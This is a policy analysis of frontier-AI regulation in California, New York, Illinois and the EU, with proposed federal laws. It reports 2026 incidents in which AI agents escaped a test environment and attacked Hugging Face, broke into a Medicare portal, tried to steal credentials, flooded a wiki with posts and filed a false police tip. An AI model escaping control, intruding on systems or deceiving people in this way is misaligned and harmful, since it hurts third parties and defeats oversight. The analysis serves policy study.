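The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is one sentence long. It is substantive, because it would require Alder to mitigate the risk from its pathogen coach, but imprecise, because it doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

The safety and security chapter of the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups. A developer that signs it commits to the following process for each model with systemic risk:

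1. **Identify the risks.** The developer must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
2. **Analyse them.** It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and brings in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified.
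3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with risk tiers that it defined beforehand, leaving a safety margin for error.
4. **Act on the decision.** If the risk is unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk. If the model is already on the market, it may have to restrict or withdraw it.
5. **Report to the Commission.** It sends the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risk acceptable, and it updates the report when circumstances change.

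Other commitments are more specific. Safeguards must reasonably withstand attempts to defeat them, a requirement Alder's filter does not meet. An appendix lists security measures for model weights, including encryption, and a developer that omits one must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective. The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

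Even this code lets each developer define its own risk tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, so Alder could propose the same absurd threshold. But Alder would have to defend it to officials who can reject its reasoning, test the model themselves and require further safeguards. California's attorney general, by contrast, can act only if Alder breaks its own commitments or publishes a document that doesn't qualify as a framework.

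Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards exist. Developers who follow those standards will be legally presumed to comply, but following the code creates no such presumption and, by its own terms, is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. If a signatory breaks one of the code's measures, the Commission can fine it for the underlying conduct only after establishing a breach of the act. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. The measures therefore have more weight than ordinary advice but less than a statute. Officials can revise them without amending the act, which suits a technology that changes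 quickly.

The European and Californian laws can also reinforce each other. If Birch wrote one framework to satisfy the EU code and published it in California, California could penalise Birch for not following the commitments it made for the EU. But the code generally requires a developer to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so Birch could give the AI Office a detailed document and publish a vaguer one in California.

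### The case for starting with disclosure

California's legislators based SB 53 largely on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the report, which was published in June 2025. They thought policymakers needed better evidence about frontier AI and that developers held most of it. One of their examples was the tobacco industry, where cigarette companies had known much more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public.

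This reasoning supports requiring disclosure first, so that legislators can see which practices developers use and which ones fail, and then write better rules. In Kaplow's terms, disclosure lowers the cost of writing a good rule later. AEI also thinks lawmakers should start with transparency, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management because they have the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. The researchers don't think SB 53 is enough by itself. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Cuéllar worked on both this study and the original report, and has since joined Anthropic, so the study isn't an independent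 endorsement of the design.

The statute relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives the office no power to inspect a developer, test a model or demand the records behind a published summary. The attorney general may have general powers of investigation, but would need a reason to suspect wrongdoing before using them.

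The evidence that disclosure produces also depends on the quality of the frameworks. Legislators would learn a good deal about which tests work from Birch's summaries, while Alder's would mainly show that Alder hardly tests. If competition pushes other developers towards Alder's approach, the state could wait several years and still lack the evidence it needs for the next law. This seems the most serious problem with the argument for requiring disclosure first, because it suggests that legislators need a minimum standard of testing to learn anything.

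CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus, across the state bills and beyond, that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. This agreement makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several places. But it is weak evidence that the frameworks prevent harm, since legislators copied much of the text from one another before anyone could observe the results.

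### The objection that transparency is not enough

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, published in November 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the act a good first step but argues that a developer could meet its requirements while doing "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. Under the act, a company that discovers a substantial risk in a model already on sale has no duty to reduce it. The group also quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that industry claims need independent verification. Legislators therefore adopted the report's recommendation on disclosure but gave little force to its recommendation on verification.

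The group says SB 53 lacks a way to verify compliance, minimum standards for the commitments, the flexibility to update the law and a power to respond to emergencies. The later state laws supply some of these. Illinois's audit is a form of verification. New York's office can update what developers must report, but not the computing threshold or the definition of a catastrophic risk.

Neither state set minimum standards or created an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The group had praised the original RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding releases that posed unreasonable risks, but New York removed both provisions four months later. Two states have strengthened either the checks on whether developers keep their promises or the information developers must provide, but no state has required the promises themselves to be adequate.

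Some of the group's objections apply more to a federal law than to California's. The group accepts that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could probably repair SB 53 quickly. Congress might take many years to repair a federal law, so a weak one could last much longer. The objection about standards applies to both, because an annual amendment can't help someone whom Alder's model harms this year.

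Defenders of SB 53 can reply that no large developer would behave like Alder. Most of the leading companies published frameworks before the law required them, and they have customers and staff who care about safety. Whether the defenders are right depends on how developers act under commercial pressure, which can't be determined from the statute's text.

### The objection that the EU prescribes too much

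In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) criticise the EU for nearly the opposite fault. Their research, which Microsoft helped to fund, examines systems that choose how to achieve a user's goal. They argue that the AI Act specifies processes in so much detail that compliance becomes box-ticking. An official can verify that a company ran a test and filed the document without judging whether either did any good. Whether the Act prevents harm then depends on how well legislators predicted which processes would work.

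They also think that the act covers both too much and too little. It applies the same requirements to credit scoring in a bank and content moderation on a social network, though a process that suits the first may be useless for the second. Its demanding rules for "high-risk" systems don't clearly cover AI-generated deepfakes, because legislators drew up the categories with other uses in mind.

These examples come mostly from the act's rules on high-risk systems, which are much more detailed than Article 55. A duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks doesn't tie developers to a particular process, and it could cover a danger nobody had thought of in 2024. The objection has more force against the code. A developer with limited time may concentrate on the four risks the code names and make only a token search for others, much as the multitask model predicts. But the code also requires the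 developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and an official has to use judgment to assess that explanation.

Reed and colleagues give a better example of a risk that the EU's approach could miss. Many financial firms may use AI agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data. Without any agreement between the firms, the agents could adopt the same trading strategy and cause a sudden market crash. Each developer might test its own model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from many agents acting at once.

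A shorter law would not obviously do better. The three state laws define catastrophic risk briefly, but their definition is as fixed as anything in the EU code. It covers deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident and excludes any fall in the value of shares, so a stock market crash caused by AI agents would probably not count.

The paper also argues that reporting duties in general can discourage monitoring, because a company that monitors its systems closely collects evidence that regulators can use against it, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so Alder could avoid many reports by not looking for incidents. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, but this also rewards a developer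 for learning less.

The EU code reduces this incentive by requiring signatories to monitor models after release. The state laws require a developer to describe how it identifies incidents, and Alder could write that it reads its customers' complaints. A minimum duty to monitor would pass the test for a securing protection more easily than most additions to these laws, because a developer can't report an incident it has avoided detecting.

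## How developers have acted under these duties

Alder, the hypothetical developer that follows a weak safety framework exactly, shows how little a company could do and still comply with the state laws. There has been little time to see whether real developers would behave like Alder. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

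### What developers promise

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would have raised even the highest score to 52%.

Almost no companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, named a capability level at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for risks nobody had thought of. SB 53's ten headings don't require any of these.

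A low score doesn't prove that a company behaves dangerously, since it might test carefully but write little about it. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which looked at conduct as well as documents, found that only three of seven leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

Developers also revise their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders it had promised to protect the model's weights against. Google DeepMind strengthened its framework in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks.

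A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), it did so because it no longer thought that unilateral commitments made sense while competitors raced ahead. In the same revision, Anthropic replaced this limit on its conduct with a duty to publish regular reports on the risks from its models.

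SB 53 may have had little to do with that change. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and it kept the older policy as a voluntary one that could go beyond the law. This is reasonable for a company that wants to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine if it falls short. But it could prevent the attorney general from penalising a company that breaks its most ambitious promises, unless the company has made false or misleading statements about them.

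### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had put the model in its "high" category for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released it without them.

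OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. It said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

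OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence itself. If a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour after testing the model, its promise constrains it only weakly. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a safety framework the same way, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

The episode also shows some benefit from disclosure. The group made its case without a leak or a subpoena, by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report OpenAI published alongside the model. OpenAI then had to explain its reading in public.

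### What developers reported, and when

Most of the evidence on incident reporting comes from accidents with AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the best-documented case, on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company's researchers had asked the agent to study medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public files, though investigators have found no evidence that it reached personal information.

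Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tips from the public. | 83 |
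| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. | 92 |

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay and OpenAI for the first 83, but a reporting deadline would have affected only some of OpenAI's days. If OpenAI had been required to tell the agency within five days of recording the breach, the agency would have known roughly 24 days sooner. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by as much as 54 days.

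None of the frontier AI laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. Developers report to the state under California's law and to regulators under the EU's, so an organisation that an agent has broken into may learn of it only if the developer chooses to tell it.

Anthropic was slow to detect a less serious case. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

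In October, Anthropic described the case and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic appears to have taken both steps voluntarily, since a false tip that hurt nobody is far below SB 53's threshold for a critical safety incident.

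OpenAI was less forthcoming about the hijacked German wiki, which it disclosed only after independent researchers had. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on the dormant site, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). Once the episode was public, OpenAI said it was "past time" for standards on reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. Later in September it disclosed six more incidents, the first reports under its new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

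OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that the public has heard about only some of the incidents OpenAI knows of. There is also no way to count incidents that no developer has noticed.

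Published incident counts are a poor way to compare companies. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old records. A competitor that never looked would have fewer incidents to disclose and might seem safer.

### How one definition decides whether the EU duty applies

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines what that phrase covers, using the most prominent incident of 2026. In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about the incident.

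It may not have had to. Legislators wrote the act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, which are products built around a model, and didn't adapt it when they added duties for the models themselves. The definition covers four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
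- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to property is the only category of harm that could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face. But "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any. On this reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, lead to a different answer. Both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. The guidelines' examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code also requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach, even indirectly. Although neither document binds a court, LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the reporting duty exists to tell regulators about dangers they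 can't see for themselves.

The act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market, but the main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the act, and that OpenAI's report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

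The table applies both readings to four incidents. The entries for Hugging Face follow LawAI's analysis, and the others extend the same reasoning.

| Incident | The act's own definition | With cybersecurity breaches added | What OpenAI told the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents flood RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and some try to steal users' credentials (May) | Probably no duty | Arguably a duty, if the models were covered | Nothing |
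| Medicare portal (June) | Probably no duty | Arguably a duty, if the model was covered | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face (July) | Probably no duty | Probably a duty | It reported the incident |
| German wiki | No duty | Probably no duty | Not publicly known |

LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI had to make the initial decision about whether the law applied, and the AI Office could not review that decision because it did not know about the incident.

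OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had accepted such a standard by signing the EU code, but conceded that the wiki incident didn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. A general duty to report "anything important for safety" would have been broad enough to cover all four incidents, though OpenAI would still have been the first to judge what was important.

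California's definition is narrower still, and LawAI expects it to miss many cases in which an agent escapes and attacks another company's computers. No one has publicly confirmed that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was above the state's computing threshold, either. A state executive order has since directed officials to recommend a broader definition.

### Publishing a risk assessment

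A developer can meet a duty to publish a risk assessment even if the assessment is not very reliable. Anthropic published a report concluding that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR examined that conclusion in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

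A report of low risk is more reassuring if the developer's methods would probably have found a problem. Suppose a regulator is 80% confident that the risk is low. The developer's method gives a result of "low" in 90% of cases where the risk is low, but also in 60% of cases where it is high. A "low" result should raise the regulator's confidence only to about 86%. If the method gave that result in only 5% of high-risk cases, it should raise the regulator's confidence to about 99%. Either report would satisfy a duty to publish an assessment.

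METR's reasoning also means the conclusion could soon become outdated. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and the quality of the safeguards matters more each time.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR enough evidence to write a critical review. SB 53 would have let Anthropic publish the assessment without asking anyone outside the company to check it, as long as it disclosed that it hadn't.

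### California's case against OpenAI

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The complaint's front page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53.

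California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept experimental models under strict control while it used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

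If the state wins on nuisance, supporters of minimal specification will have a good argument that SB 53 is not the only law protecting the public. A nuisance claim concerns the harm or danger a company's conduct creates for the public, so the state can bring one even if the company has kept every promise in its framework. The court can also order the company to remove the danger. Alder, which has no ambitious promises to break, would be more exposed to such a claim than to one under SB 53.

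But the state sued four months after the attack and still had trouble finding out what had happened. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, general powers of investigation are a slow substitute for a duty to report. Regulators elsewhere may face the same difficulty. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described a growing number of official inquiries into developers' security as companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework from President Trump.

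### Protections that no law required

Developers have sometimes done much more than the law requires. In July 2026 OpenAI took a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards, then published a candid account of the problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised both decisions in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. He also wrote that OpenAI had kept the account off its official social media channel for fear that people would see it as hype. Customers and investors may not always reward a company for being open about its failures.

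Outside assessors now work inside the companies, which is probably the strongest evidence that contingent protections can arise. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

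OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These assessors can see far more than the state laws allow regulators to. Like Illinois's auditors, an assessor with an employee's access could catch Birch skipping a week of tests. It could also tell the public that Alder's tests were too weak.

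The companies still control some important terms. They chose the assessors and helped decide what the assessors may examine. Even a narrow right to redact can matter a great deal. In November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

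The assessors are also in a weaker position than the bank examiners they have been compared with. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. Assessors can warn the public about a dangerous release, but their published terms don't give them power to stop one. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors, so either company could presumably end the arrangement when the agreement allows, or decline to renew it. Ending it would be embarrassing and might prompt legislators to act, which gives the companies some reason to continue, but that reason would be weakest if competitors had no assessors or the public had stopped paying attention.

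It is hard to say how much the existing laws contributed to these arrangements. The EU code already calls for signatories to use independent evaluators for most models with systemic risk, so some outside access was likely anyway. The companies also acted after a summer of embarrassing incidents, while investigations were under way and stricter bills were before Congress. Without that pressure, they might not have adopted these voluntary protections.

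There is no good comparison group for isolating the effect of these duties. The EU's commitments are more detailed than California's, but the same large companies operate in both places, usually with the same models and staff. If OpenAI improves its monitoring, outsiders can't easily tell whether European officials, Californian prosecutors or its customers prompted the change.

Chinese developers have more detailed duties. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains, they must pass a security assessment before offering many public AI services, and a recommended national standard gives technical specifications for 31 categories of risk. But these mostly concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. For catastrophic risks, Chinese developers have mainly made voluntary pledges. Seventeen companies promised in December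 2024 to test their models before release and throughout their use. One of them, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but has not published the results.

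## Proposals for the next laws: a general duty, outside audits or detailed standards

In 2026, members of Congress drafted several laws that would require more of frontier developers than a published plan. Some would add a general duty, and others outside checks or detailed standards. In a 2024 proposal, Schuett and colleagues explain when each of these approaches makes sense.

### Broad duties first, specific rules later

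Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators begin with broad duties, such as reducing the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and add specific rules as safety practice matures. A requirement can be more specific when people understand the risk well, know which behaviour reduces it and badly need to know in advance what the law requires. Companies' incentives also matter because a company that shares the law's aim will probably interpret a vague duty sensibly.

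Whether a legislature, an agency or a standards body should fill in the details depends on who has the knowledge, who can update the requirement quickly, whose interests match the law's aim, and whether each body can oversee the one it delegates to. Preventing misuse, for example, calls for an abstract duty because the best techniques keep changing. A standards body could specify how well a model must resist attempts to bypass its refusals and let developers decide how to achieve that.

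Broad duties would need close supervision. Regulators would have the right to information, the power to investigate and enough discretion to make companies change their practices. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new system, as offshore oil operators do before running a platform, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent evaluators would test models and check whether companies had kept their promises. Governments would also have to hire experts urgently.

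Wide discretion is useful because officials can judge one company's precautions more easily than they can write a rule that suits every company. An official who found Alder's definition of a dangerous capability absurd could demand a better one without waiting for the legislature. But officials may fail to use their discretion, as happened with Northern Rock, or may use it to punish a company they dislike.

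The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong. The table compares each assumption with the situation in late 2026.

| Assumption in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast. | Mostly true. Escaped agents have made loss of control less hypothetical, but METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. |
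| Many safety practices are immature. | Partly true. The EU code lists measures for securing weights, but the best published framework scored only 35% against practice in other industries. |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices. | Mostly true, since they have the models and most of the researchers. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. | True. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened commitments with competitors in mind. |
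| Regulators lack expertise and information. | True in the American states, and partly true in the EU, whose AI Office did not hear about every incident. |
| Regulators can assess practices better than they can write detailed rules. | Largely untested. The EU has had enforcement powers only since August. |
| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. | True of the largest companies, less so of a start-up just above the computing threshold. |

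Most of the assumptions still hold, which supports broad duties for testing and safeguards. Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption about incentives gives reasons against both broad and detailed duties. A company that puts profit first may exploit a vague duty, but it may also comply with a detailed one without making anything safer.

The EU has come closest to this plan, with short duties in the act, a detailed code and an office that can demand changes. The American states have neither a broad duty to reduce risk nor a supervisor who can judge whether a framework is good enough.

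### California's vetoed attempt at a broad duty

California nearly enacted a much more demanding law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and hire an outside auditor every year. Critical harm included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

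Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his part in SB 1047 in a long post in December 2026, which 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) summarises. He recalled that all the big companies hated the bill, and he expected a veto unless at least one of them was neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, which asked legislators to cut back enforcement before any harm had occurred and rely more on penalties afterwards. The legislature accepted some of the company's suggestions, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

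Newsom vetoed it anyway. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold was probably not the main obstacle. SB 53 left out the duty of care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the annual audit. The federal proposals of 2026 bring back all three in various combinations.

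### Relying on ordinary liability

Some opponents of new duties think existing law is enough. President Trump said in September 2026 that existing authorities provide adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). On this view, a developer that causes harm should face the same lawsuits and prosecutions as any other company, and the prospect of damages should make developers careful.

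Liability has several advantages. Nobody has to predict which tests will matter, since a court can look at what went wrong. A developer can choose the cheapest precaution that works, and may be liable even for a danger that no legislator thought of. Because the penalty depends on harm, staff also have no reason to put paperwork ahead of looking for dangers, which avoids the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

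The advantages are weakest for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $200 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth buying for society but not for the company. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, though insurers have little data for setting prices and would probably cap their coverage.

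Victims also need evidence, but they may not know which model their attackers used, and California's attorney general says he had trouble getting basic facts from OpenAI even with a subpoena. Lawmakers can make cases easier to win, as a House Democrat proposed in a draft bill in the autumn, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would increase the pressure on developers to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for, such as a break-in that costs its victim a few million dollars, but would do much less to prevent an accident that would bankrupt the developer.

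### A duty of care with a supervisor

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The duty would apply before anyone got hurt. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block certain models, although companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

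This plan fits Schuett and colleagues' proposal because it combines a broad duty with someone who can check compliance. It would also cover a developer like Alder. If the secretary asked why a model that coaches novices in making pathogens was safe to release, Alder could not justify the release just by saying that its own framework allowed it.

The duty would depend heavily on the word "reasonable", and Reuters could not determine what would qualify. In the experiments on ambiguous rules, people with money to gain often exploited the ambiguity. The Commerce Department already has AI safety researchers, but it would need enough of them to review several companies' tests at once. If the department rarely asked for proof, the duty would do little more than make companies liable to government lawsuits.

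The duty's scope was unsettled too. The negotiators included Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty limited to those threats would not cover most of 2026's accidents, in which agents broke into other organisations' computers. The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, as *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported.

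### Outside evaluation in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on outside checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, after circulating a much broader draft called the Great American AI Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. The bill's duties increase with company size, measured by revenue and spending on AI development.

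| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large developers | The same, plus a published safety framework, an annual independent audit and federal registration |
| Very large developers, roughly five companies | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

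The case for outside evaluation is that legislators can require it without knowing which tests are best. A good evaluator can choose tests suited to the model, notice when the developer has chosen convenient ones, and give legislators evidence for more specific rules later. Evaluation also supports disclosure by giving officials results to compare with a developer's claims.

The bill would also improve on the state laws by requiring developers to report unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody got hurt. OpenAI would therefore very probably have had to report the agents' escape before the Hugging Face attack.

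The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model, including one a company used only internally, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer would get a prompt hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

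The bill gives the new federal office no power to subpoena documents or investigate an incident. Verification organisations must tell the secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent danger, but only very large developers have to hire them. For smaller companies, the government would depend more on the companies' own incident reports and on reports from the public, which the bill also allows. Employees could submit such reports too, but the sponsors left out the June draft's whistleblower protection.

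### An agency that sets standards and can stop a release

An agency could also decide how safe a model must be and refuse to allow one that fell short. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act move in this direction, with government safety standards in one and approval before release in the other. Amodei argued for something similar in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal:

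- A qualified third party tests every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse.
- The government can block or reverse a release if the risk in one of those areas is unacceptable.
- Evaluators are either government officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
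- Developers must secure their model weights and report incidents promptly.

An agency's standard would apply to every developer, so Alder could no longer choose its own threshold for danger. A competitor that wanted to test longer would also lose less by doing so. And the agency could update the standard much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

Amodei supported disclosure laws in 2025 because he thought nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. By June 2026 he believed that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had shown that such risks were real. This is a good reason to require more than disclosure, but it answers only one of Schuett and colleagues' questions. Legislators can be sure that a model is dangerous without knowing which safeguards would make it safe, and they need to know both to write a detailed standard.

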